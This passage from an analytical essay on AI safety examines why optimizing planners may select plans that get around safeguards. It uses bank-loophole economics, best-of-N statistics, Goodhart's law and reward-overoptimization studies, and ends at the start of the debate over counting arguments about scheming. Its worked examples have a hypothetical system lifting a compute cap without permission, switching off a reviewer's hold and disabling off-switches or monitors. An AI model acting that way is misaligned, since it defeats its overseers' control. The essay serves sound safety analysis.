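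Such a setting is part of the world the system models, like an administrator who reads the logs or a monitor that stops the job. If the system has an action that changes the setting, the search scores plans that change it alongside plans that leave it alone, and which scores higher depends on the odds of being caught. The argument about circumvention applies most directly here, because the safeguard may not appear in either the objective or the rules of the search.

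One cap can take more than one of these forms. A company might enforce it with a setting on a server, leave any command for changing the setting out of the agent's tools, and, during training, penalise attempts to change it. Removing the command works like a restriction built into the solver only if no other tool can change the setting. It is also harder to say what the solver is in a language model, because no line of code lists the plans the model may consider. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a model treats a blocked path as fixed or as a problem to solve.

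### What banks paid to loosen a rule

Economists can observe shadow prices where firms pay to get around a rule. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, introduced the method with American fuel-economy standards, which gave carmakers a bonus for making flexible-fuel vehicles. A carmaker that maximises profit will use this loophole until it costs as much, at the margin, as actually improving fuel economy. They used the loophole's observable cost to estimate that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost just $9 to $27 per vehicle.

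In *The shadow cost of bank capital requirements*, Kisin and Manela (2016) applied the same idea to the largest American banks. Regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with capital (mostly shareholders' money) rather than borrowing. Most of these rules give riskier assets more weight. Bankers have long complained that capital is expensive, but nobody had measured what the requirement cost them.

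Before the 2008 crisis, a bank could hold loans through a conduit, a separate entity that raised money by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper. The bank guaranteed the conduit's funding, so it effectively kept the risk. *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, Manela's summary for a Harvard law blog, explains that the rules counted none of these guarantees towards the bank's assets before 2004, and only 10% of them afterwards. The bank could therefore hold less capital against its actual risks while keeping its official ratio within the rules.

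The conduit's commercial paper paid slightly more interest than ordinary commercial paper from financial firms, and Kisin and Manela used that difference, after tax, as the cost of the loophole. If a bank puts some of its assets through a conduit but could put in more, the last dollar it moved must have cost about as much as the capital relief was worth, or the bank would have moved more or less. The shadow price of the capital rule is therefore the extra cost of financing a dollar through the conduit, divided by the resulting improvement in the capital ratio.

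The sample covered 18 bank holding companies that sponsored and guaranteed conduits, with data from late 2002 to mid-2007. In slides for an earlier draft of *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, Kisin and Manela (2015) checked whether these banks fitted the method. The banks' main capital ratio averaged 9%, against about 13% for other banks, so the rule constrained them more. They kept only about 1% to 3% of their assets in conduits, so they had not used up the loophole. The method also requires that borrowers place no special value on loans financed through conduits.

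The researchers estimated that raising the required ratio by one percentage point would have cost all the participating banks together about $220 million a year. The average was $14 million per bank, or only 0.4% of annual profits. The interest difference might miss some of the loophole's cost, so the researchers also calculated a deliberately generous upper bound of about $140 million for the average bank.

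Manela points out that such a low price is puzzling when banks fight higher requirements so hard. One explanation is that capital really is cheap. Another is that the rule was ineffective, and raising the official ratio cost banks little because they could avoid raising the real one. Under one standard set of assumptions about the cost of capital, the researchers calculated that regulators would have to raise the requirement by ten percentage points to increase banks' real capital ratios by one.

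This makes it harder to judge safeguards by their shadow prices. In the compute example, a low price meant that the system had little to gain from a looser cap, but for the banks it may have meant that they already had a cheap way around the rule. If tightening a limit barely affects an agent's output, an engineer therefore needs to check whether the limit was slack or the agent was already getting what it needed in a way the limit didn't count.

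A second loophole in bank regulation implies that banks would pay more to reduce their required capital. The Basel I accord of 1988 required banks to hold capital against unused corporate credit lines lasting more than a year, but not against shorter ones. Liberty Street Economics' *The Cost of Regulatory Capital* (2018), a post by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that 364-day credit lines barely existed before the rule, became common soon after it took effect, and declined once Basel II was about to remove much of their advantage. The economists inferred from the discounts on short credit lines that banks would pay at least four cents to reduce their required capital by a dollar. Kisin and Manela's baseline works out to well under one cent a year, though for a different loophole about a decade later.

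*The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2024) found that banks with less capital would give up twice as much fee income for each dollar of relief. This is what the theory predicts, since a tighter constraint has a higher shadow price. Kisin and Manela's slides show only a slight increase for banks closer to the limit, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These studies are good evidence that ordinary organizations will spend money to loosen a rule that binds them, even when they aren't hostile to its purpose. The 364-day credit line is an especially clear case of the nearest unblocked strategy, since it was one day short of the point at which the rule applied. But most banks did not use the conduit loophole. The 18 sponsors, out of more than 2,500 bank holding companies, were about 100 times larger than the average one. Kisin and Manela's model includes a fixed cost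 of using conduits, which would help to explain the difference, because a small bank has less capital relief over which to spread that cost. In the compute example, the cost of 10 similarly made it pointless to attack a cap of 39.

The studies are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would attempt circumvention. They infer the price by assuming that firms maximise profit, so they cannot also show that an optimizer will act on that price. The banks' loophole was also legal and well known. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, described its effect on capital requirements in 2003. A bank that used it did not run the risk that the system faces in the compute example, where it might be caught and left with nothing. Lifting a cap without permission is more like fraud than like a 364-day loan, and a firm's use of a tax-efficient or capital-efficient contract does not show that it is willing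 to commit fraud.

Banks also answer to investors. Chen (2022) found that investors marked down the shares of banks that guaranteed conduits when the short maturity of the commercial paper left the bank with the credit losses. Banks whose value was more sensitive to the cost of these guarantees held more capital as a buffer. Investors thus imposed part of the cost that the rule did not. An AI agent has no shareholders, so a similar penalty would have to come from its objective or from people who can see what it is doing and respond.

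## Why comparing more plans brings unusual ones to the top

The system in the compute job compared five plans. A search that scores thousands of candidates can pick a very different kind of plan, even if the task and objective stay the same. The explanation comes from order statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest, second-largest and so on of a set of random draws.

### The best of many draws

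Suppose a planner generates N candidate plans independently, and their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score stays near 0 however many plans there are, but the best score keeps rising. On average, the best score is about 1.5 with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.4 with 100,000. For large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so each further gain takes many more candidates than the last.

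When a search compares N plans, the winner usually comes from about the top 1/N of the score distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates, about half of winners come from above the 99th percentile. A group of plans can therefore be too rare to affect any average and still supply most of the winners, if it is common enough among the very highest scores.

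### One plan in a thousand

Let ordinary plans score as above, and let one plan in 1,000 circumvent a safeguard. The circumventing plans score 3 on average, with the same standard deviation of 1. The chance that the top plan is a circumventing one is

*P*(N) = ∫ N × 0.001 × φ(*x* − 3) × *F*(*x*)^(N−1) d*x*

where *F*(*x*) = 0.999 Φ(*x*) + 0.001 Φ(*x* − 3). Here φ is the bell curve itself and Φ(*x*) is the share of it that lies below *x*. For each score *x*, the formula multiplies the density of circumventing plans at *x* by the chance that all the other plans score lower, then adds up the results. The table gives the answer for this case and for two others, in which only the scores of the circumventing plans change.

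| Plans compared | Mean 3, same spread | Mean −1, same spread | Mean 0, double spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.015% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.002% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 48% | 0.002% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 75% |

With 10 plans, the search has only a 1% chance of generating a circumventing plan, so it almost never selects one. With 2,000 plans, it generates two circumventing plans on average, and they score about as well as the best ordinary plans. With 100,000 plans, it generates about 100, and the best of them scores around 5.5, compared with around 4.4 for the best ordinary plan.

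If circumventing plans average −1, the best of those 100 scores only about 1.5 and has almost no chance of winning. In that case, broadening the search lowers the chance of circumvention from 1 in 1,000 for a single random plan to less than 1 in 100,000. If they average 0 but vary twice as much, the best of 100 scores about 5.0, which is usually enough to win. Most of these plans are no better than ordinary ones and many are much worse, but the bad ones don't affect the result because the search keeps only the winner.

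A broader search therefore favours whichever plans are over-represented among the highest scores, whether or not they circumvent a safeguard. The argument about safeguards depends on the extra assumption that circumventing plans score higher than ordinary ones or vary more in their scores. That may well be true if a cap is tight. Other unusual plans can also come out on top. If another plan in every 1,000 used some untried but permitted way of speeding up the code, and these plans also averaged 3, they would win as often as the circumventing ones. A ceiling on the score also limits the effect, as in the version of the compute job that was small enough to finish under the cap.

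The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, so it doesn't show how common such plans are. Assuming independent draws is also a simplification, because many planners improve on their earlier candidates. This could lead them to a rare group much sooner or keep them away from it altogether.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a system that generates N answers, discards those a safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer left. In its toy example, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, while 1% are unsafe and pass by mistake. The unsafe answers are worth less (0.2 against 0.8), but the errors in their scores vary five times as much. The system returns an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time when N is 1 and 99.96% of the time when N is 8,192. If it picks at random among the answers that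 pass, the rate hardly changes with N, so the increase comes from ranking the answers by score.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that the chance of picking an unsafe answer approaches certainty as N grows if a score threshold can be chosen for each N so that the expected number of safe answers above it approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. The filter can fail in this way even if it is extremely accurate on average.

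In their experiment with real language models, they drew 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and a separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. With one scoring model, the share of unsafe picks rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another scoring model and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. The effect was thus much smaller than in the toy example, and its direction depended on the scoring model.

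### Predicted and actual results

A high score can mean a good plan or a lucky overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2. The disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ in value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be a good one. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm this in a correction to their simulated figures.

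The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, and to move unreliable estimates further. If true values and errors are both normal and the errors average zero, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + (score − prior mean) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

In the double-spread column of the table, circumventing plans have a variance of 4. Suppose only 1 of this reflects real differences in how well the plans would work, and the other 3 is error. This is plausible, since a planner probably has little experience of what happens after someone lifts a cap without permission. A circumventing plan that scores 5 is then worth only 1.25 on average. If the ordinary plans' scores are accurate, the search chooses it over an ordinary plan worth 4.4. A planner that corrected the scores for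 this error would almost never make that choice.

The correction doesn't help if the circumventing plans actually serve the objective better. With a mean of 3 and accurate scores, there is no overestimate to remove. Better prediction therefore weakens only one version of the argument. A more accurate planner will stop choosing circumventions that only looked good, but it will more reliably choose the ones that work.

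### When the objective is the wrong measure

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of the objective may be a poor guide to what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided the law into four forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains in plain terms. All four can occur in the compute job, where the objective counts completed simulation runs but people want useful climate science.

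In the regressional form, the measure is an imperfect guide, so selecting for high values also selects for noise in the measure. Some of the plans with the most runs are ahead because they include many short, uninformative ones. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. For example, counting runs may work well while the system keeps to 50 processors, but beyond that each extra run may displace someone else's more important job. In the causal form, a plan raises the measure without affecting what the measure was tracking, such as by adding entries to the log of completed runs. In the adversarial form, someone else exploits the measure, as when a supplier who knows that the system chooses software by advertised speed exaggerates that speed.

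The extremal form matters particularly for safeguards. People tend to write an objective with the existing restrictions in mind, and may leave out anything those restrictions already protect. The engineer had no reason to include harm to other users in the objective, because the cap already prevented that harm. Once the system gets past the cap, it is operating in a range where nobody has checked the objective.

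In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing such an objective indefinitely makes people arbitrarily badly off. For example, suppose a team divides 10 hours a day between running simulations and supervising the system, and people's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of simulation hours plus the natural logarithm of supervision hours. An objective that counts only simulation improves whenever hours move from supervision to simulation. Satisfaction is 3.2 with an even split, 2.2 with 9 hours of simulation and 1 of supervision, and −2.3 with 9.99 and 0.01. As supervision time approaches zero, satisfaction falls without limit, though the objective keeps improving slightly.

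The neglected attribute declines because it uses a resource that could serve the objective instead. If supervision took no time from simulation, the system would gain nothing by reducing supervision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can get better results if the objective can refer to the full state of the world, or if they can update the objective over time. To update it, people must keep the power to change the system, which a safeguard may be meant to protect.

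In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a very capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and has an objective that penalises outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Like Arbital, they argue that there are too many such plans to forbid in advance. They go further for objectives that depend only on outcomes, proving that, under their assumptions, a safe one would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

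The proof's main weakness is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. The proof also covers groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but it still assumes that no group gives information about another. People who dislike one kind of blackout probably dislike most other kinds, and a system that has learned from human writing could plausibly work that out.

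### When errors have heavy tails

How badly a broad search can go wrong depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A value 10 standard deviations above the mean practically never occurs in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one it is rare but not negligible.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a plan's score as its true value plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, extremely large errors are so rare that a very high score still indicates high value. If the error has a heavier tail than the value does, a very high score most likely comes from a large error, and the plan's true value is probably about average. They prove that, under certain conditions, selecting for ever higher scores then yields plans no better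 than random ones. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although an average plan need not be a disaster.

Selection can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it makes things worse. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can cause harm if they vary most for the worst options. A broader search then tends to select the option with the most variable error, so the outcome can be worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, this happened with scores that ranked pairs of options correctly about 83% of the time.

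Testing with a moderate N cannot rule out heavy-tailed error, because a defect that affects one plan in a million will rarely appear in a search of 1,000. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates, with errors whose tails varied in heaviness. With the heaviest tails, the true value of the selected candidate rose and then fell as N increased to 512. With a milder heavy tail, it rose throughout, although their theorem implies that it would eventually fall.

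Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of results on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about these models, but it is weaker evidence about agents that act in the world, since the scores were for pieces of text. The proofs of good outcomes also assume that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption.

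### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers usually study these effects with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks one. To say how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary behaviour, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-N it is

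KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The winner's rank, expressed as a fraction *u* between 0 and 1, has density N*u*^(N−1), and the formula is the average logarithm of that density over the winners. The factor N contributes log N, and the power of *u* contributes −(N − 1)/N. The divergence is 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. The formula assumes that the answers are all different. If a model has only a few possible answers, further draws repeat them and the true divergence levels off below the formula's value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples of this.

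Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements, with models from the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then selected answers with a small model and checked them against the large one. The small model's scores kept rising with N, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. The large model's scores closely followed

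*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the small model and its training data. This curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data postponed or reduced the decline.

Regressional Goodhart with independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the true score, because it would make the true score lag behind the predicted one but never decrease. The cause must have been something else, such as errors with heavier tails or the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

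Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of selection depends on the training data. They repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tried N up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in their main test, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory implies that N should increase roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A much larger N adds little or risks over-optimization.

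The decline appears in some experiments but not in others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N grew. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, fell while the reward score kept rising, with N no higher than 48. But Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K with up to 256 answers and four reward models they chose themselves.

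Gui and colleagues also examined 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. All six involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between 2 answers and lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by 32. For three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by as much as 17 points. Most of the reward models therefore worked well with this amount of selection, and an average over all the tasks would have hidden the failures.

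These experiments show that selecting answers by an imperfect score can result in bad ones. They confirm the statistical part of the argument, including the conclusion that the outcome depends on which options score highest. They don't show a system getting past a safeguard, since a wrong answer to a mathematics problem doesn't bypass any restriction.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a rare behaviour will turn up when a model handles far more requests than its developer tested, using the test requests most likely to trigger it. For each request, they measure the probability *p* that the model will show the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the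 share of requests above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

One of their tests concerned choices that would give a model more power, help it avoid being shut down, or move its own files elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for an AI assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions under each. Using results from at most 1,000 sets, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among up to 90,000 sets. The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for a simpler method that assumed the converted scores were normally distributed. The error was 0.14 when no question in the small sample had reached a probability of one half, so the method was less accurate where developers would most need it.

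Over many requests, a rare bad choice can appear simply because it has many chances to. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per request has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 requests. Plan search differs because it also selects for high scores, which could make the same behaviour much more or less common. Forecasts of rare behaviour also assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does with real tools. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for such testing by steering a model towards the harmful behaviour and then correcting for the steering.

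### Stopping at a good-enough plan

A planner could also accept the first plan that scores above some bar. In the original example, where plans that circumvent the safeguard score 3 on average, a planner with a bar of 2 would consider about 42 plans on average before stopping. Of the plans it accepted, 3.6% would circumvent the safeguard. That share stays the same even if the planner could consider 100,000 plans, whereas picking the best of 100,000 leads to circumvention 99% of the time.

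Stopping early protects against circumventing plans, but a higher bar removes that protection by making the planner search longer. With a bar of 3, the planner considers about 540 plans, and 27% of those it accepts circumvent safeguards. With a bar of 4, it considers about 5,300, and the share rises to 83%. Kwa and colleagues analyse the same kind of selection, a random choice among all plans above a bar. They find that heavy-tailed error causes the same problem as the bar rises, with the accepted plans eventually becoming no better than average.

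Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: some limited amount of optimization can do better than none, even with a very crude objective. The proof shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, but not where to set the limit. Gui and colleagues offer a practical method for best-of-N. They check the highest-scoring answers on one half of the data, reduce N if those answers are bad, and test the new limit on the other half. In the six combinations with bad top answers, this improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points over always using N = 32. The method needs someone who can tell which answers are truly good, and that is harder to judge for a plan that would take months to carry out.

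The choice of plan also depends on how a planner treats its target. In the compute job, suppose the engineer asks for at least 700 runs, and the system accepts any plan with an expected total that high. Both plans that involve asking the administrator qualify, and so does lifting the cap without permission, so the system chooses whichever it considers first. If it instead looks for the plan most likely to reach 700, it is maximizing again, and it lifts the cap without permission because that succeeds 90% of the time, while asking succeeds 40% of the time. With a target of 600 runs, it speeds up the code instead, because that is certain to reach the target.

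## How common circumventing plans are and how deep they lie

The calculations about large searches assumed that one plan in 1,000 gets past a safeguard. The realistic share depends on how much weight each plan gets, as well as on how many plans get past the safeguard. The number of steps in those plans also matters, because a search can't select a plan it never reaches.

### A share needs a weighting

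Suppose a program has to send a report to a client, and a hold stops all outgoing reports until a reviewer approves them. At each step the program can take any of ten actions, four of which do nothing useful.

| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the data | Nothing | Data loaded |
| Write the report | Data loaded | Report written |
| Ask the reviewer, who always agrees | Report written | Hold off |
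| Get administrator access | Nothing | Access |
| Switch the hold off | Access | Hold off |
| Send the report | Report written, hold off | Report sent |

The shortest plan that works has four steps: load, write, ask and send. A plan that switches the hold off without approval has five, because two extra steps replace asking. These two steps can come before, between or after loading and writing, which allows six different orders. Six of the seven plans with no wasted steps therefore circumvent the safeguard, though other ways of counting give very different shares.

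| Successful plans counted | Share that switch the hold off before approval |
|---|---|
| No wasted steps, equal weight | 86% |
| No wasted steps, each extra step divides the weight by ten | 38% |
| All five-step sequences, equal weight | 12% |
| All eight-step sequences, equal weight | 31% |
| Sequences of unlimited length, equal weight | 69% |
| Plans from a generator that copies staff who ask 99 times in 100 | 1% |

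Longer sequences raise the share because switching the hold off takes two particular steps, while getting approval takes three. If the program picks steps at random for long enough, it completes the two-step route first 11 times in 16.

Weighting plans by length depends on which actions are used to describe them, though it looks more principled than weighting them equally. If a single action replaced "get access" and "switch the hold off", both kinds of plan would take four steps, and the 38% would become 75% without any change to the office or its rules.

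*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online essay, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Choosing both endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4. Each method treats a different set of choices as equally likely, so the puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

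The relevant weighting for predicting what a particular program will do is the one its own plan generator applies. The other rows in the table describe programs that may never exist.

### Steps and branching

With ten actions available at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 100 million eight-step plans. A program that checks a million plans a second finishes the three-step plans in a thousandth of a second and the eight-step plans in under two minutes. Twelve-step plans would take it more than 11 days, and fifteen-step plans more than 30 years. Blind forward search, which starts from the present situation and tries every plan, therefore misses deep plans however well they would score.

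Random sampling can also miss circumventing plans. Of the 100,000 five-step sequences in the report example, only six send the report by switching the hold off. A sample of 1,000 sequences has about a 6% chance of containing one of them. It has a 37% chance of containing one that asks the reviewer, because that route takes only four steps and the remaining step can be any action.

How deep a plan lies also depends on the size of a step. Getting administrator access may take hundreds of keystrokes, but a language model can write "get the hold lifted" as one line of a plan and leave the details for later. The model may then be unable to carry out that line. Language models also favor some continuations over others, so a model may produce a familiar routine of twenty steps more readily than an unfamiliar one of three.

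### Working back from the goal

In the 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, which used means-ends analysis instead of searching blindly. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, the program made removing the obstacle a new goal and repeated the same steps.

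STRIPS, a planner Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, defined each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A planner of this kind can turn every unmet precondition into a subgoal.

In the report example, the planner works backward from "report sent". Only one action produces that result, and it requires that the report be written and the hold be off, neither of which is true yet. Removing the hold therefore becomes a subgoal after one backward step, even though the program would do it late in the plan. One step further back, the planner finds two actions that would remove the hold, asking for it to be lifted and switching it off. Asking requires a written report, which the plan needs anyway. Switching it off requires access, which one more action provides. At this point the planner has considered six actions and has had only one real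 choice to make, between asking and switching the hold off.

This procedure treats the hold, like the missing data, as a fact that must change before the program can send the report.

How the planner handles the hold depends on its list of actions. If it prefers short plans, it asks the reviewer. If the reviewer is on leave and a designer deletes that action, the planner switches the hold off. If the designer deletes the switch instead, even an exhaustive search finds no way around the hold. The designer could also require "reviewer approved" rather than "hold off" before sending, because switching the hold off doesn't produce an approval. In a real office, though, an approval is probably a database entry, so this change works only if the program has no other way to create that entry.

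Backward planning exposes some safeguards earlier than others. A cap or an approval step blocks a particular action, so it becomes an unmet precondition as soon as the planner selects that action. An off-switch blocks nothing until somebody presses it. Under the STRIPS assumptions that actions work and nobody interferes, a planner could finish its plan without considering the off-switch. To find a reason to disable it, a planner has to estimate the chance that someone will use it. Simple planners would therefore probably run into caps and approval steps well before they had any reason to disable a monitor.

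The savings also depend on how many actions could satisfy each subgoal. With two candidates at each of eight levels there are 256 combinations, but with ten candidates there are 100 million again. Backward planning makes a circumventing plan easy to find when few things could remove the obstacle and the planner knows what they are. Language models have no explicit list of preconditions, but they have learned from many texts in which people ask what is standing in their way, so they may be able to do the same easily.

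### Similar plans after a ban

A designer who sees a bad plan may ban it. In the report example, banning one of the six circumventing sequences leaves five that differ only in the order of their steps, which is a small example of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

Arbital describes the general pattern as a series of objectives. People dislike the best plan under the current objective, so they add a penalty that covers it. At first, the best plan under the new objective looks acceptable. Then the system becomes more capable and can reach more plans, and the best of them closely resembles the original, changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

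In Arbital's story about a system that aims at human happiness, the programmers eventually ban forcing drugs on people. The system then plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and finally to run an advertising campaign. After the programmers add a penalty for persuasion, it goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish. It seems safe until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit if it resists, and it finds a way to alter brains directly. A test before then would have found nothing wrong, because the next bad plan was not yet available to it.

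The argument requires selection by consequences, a domain too rich to describe fully, and designers who lack an exact specification of what they value. The report example, like noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), doesn't meet the second condition. It has only ten actions, so anyone can see that banning the switch removes all six plans.

Chess is rich enough, but it fails the third precondition because a program can be given an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of good play. Arbital adds that a weak program might still get around a patch. If an early chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board, banning that might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

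Arbital recommends limiting a system to approved kinds of plan rather than allowing everything outside a list of bans. This also rules out good plans that nobody thought to approve.

A system might also work out what a ban is for. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one. A better robot would infer from such bans that it should leave all vases alone. The hope is that a system given enough varied bans, such as bans on vacuuming the cat or using bleach on paintings, could infer very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children.

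A commenter there was optimistic, arguing that neural networks tend to fit the simplest rule that matches the data, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. For example, if people reward a system by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be a simpler explanation of the evidence than whatever they meant to reward. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

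Paul Christiano objected that few sensible developers would build such designs. The Arbital entry replies that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space, and predicts that even systems guided by human approval will end up doing so. If that prediction is wrong, the sequence of patches never starts.

### The random-plan argument

Rob Bensinger makes a much stronger claim about plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that someone could write down, weighted by length in some formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast-running whole-brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain in software. Bensinger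 argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger gives three reasons. First, a project this hard usually requires gaining capabilities that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, the project is more likely to succeed if the plan also gathers resources and eliminates threats. Third, people are both a resource and a threat, since their bodies, food and air are usable material and they could build a rival system. He writes that "the danger is in the cognitive work", so the danger doesn't depend on self-awareness or on anything peculiar to agents.

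To link the argument to real systems, Bensinger says he expects current machine learning to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither approximates machine-learning systems particularly well. He uses the comparison to argue that people trust ambitious plans because those plans have so far been weak or have come from human brains.

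One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* questioned the weighting by length, because a plan that takes over the world might well be longer than one that just does the job and would then get less weight. The compute job gives a rough example. Asking for more processors worked 40% of the time, and lifting the cap without permission worked 90% of the time. Learning only that a plan succeeded therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the unauthorised plan by 90/40, or 2.25. If each extra step divides a plan's weight by ten, one extra step in the unauthorised plan more than cancels that advantage.

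The balance may change for very hard goals. If a modest plan has one chance in a million of succeeding and a plan that first seizes resources has one chance in ten, selecting for success favors the second plan by a factor of 100,000, enough to offset nearly five extra steps. Bensinger's argument is therefore much more plausible for whole-brain emulation than for sending a report. It also concerns lethal plans, which are presumably only a small share of the plans that get past some safeguard.

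Another commenter agreed that most short plans for such a goal would be dangerous, but expected them to look like instructions to run an obscure program and then do whatever it recommends. On this view, the shortest plans are so strange that they give little guidance about real AI. Bensinger answered that this would be interesting to know, but that the danger would still lie in the plans themselves. He thinks recognizing this makes clear why it is not enough to have the system recommend plans for people to carry out.

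In a reply in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that human plans also come from search but don't look randomly sampled, which is evidence against expecting search in general to produce plans that look random. He added that any method of generating plans can be described as random sampling under some weighting, so anyone making the argument has to specify the weighting and how it differs from a human one. A defender suggested that the difference is that human plans reflect human biology and culture, which a neural network lacks. Others replied that language models learn from human writing and pick up some of the same habits. This seems to be the part of the disagreement that evidence could settle.

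### The dispute over counting

Pope developed the objection with Nora Belrose in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). They were writing about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to protect some other goal. They attack the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave honestly.

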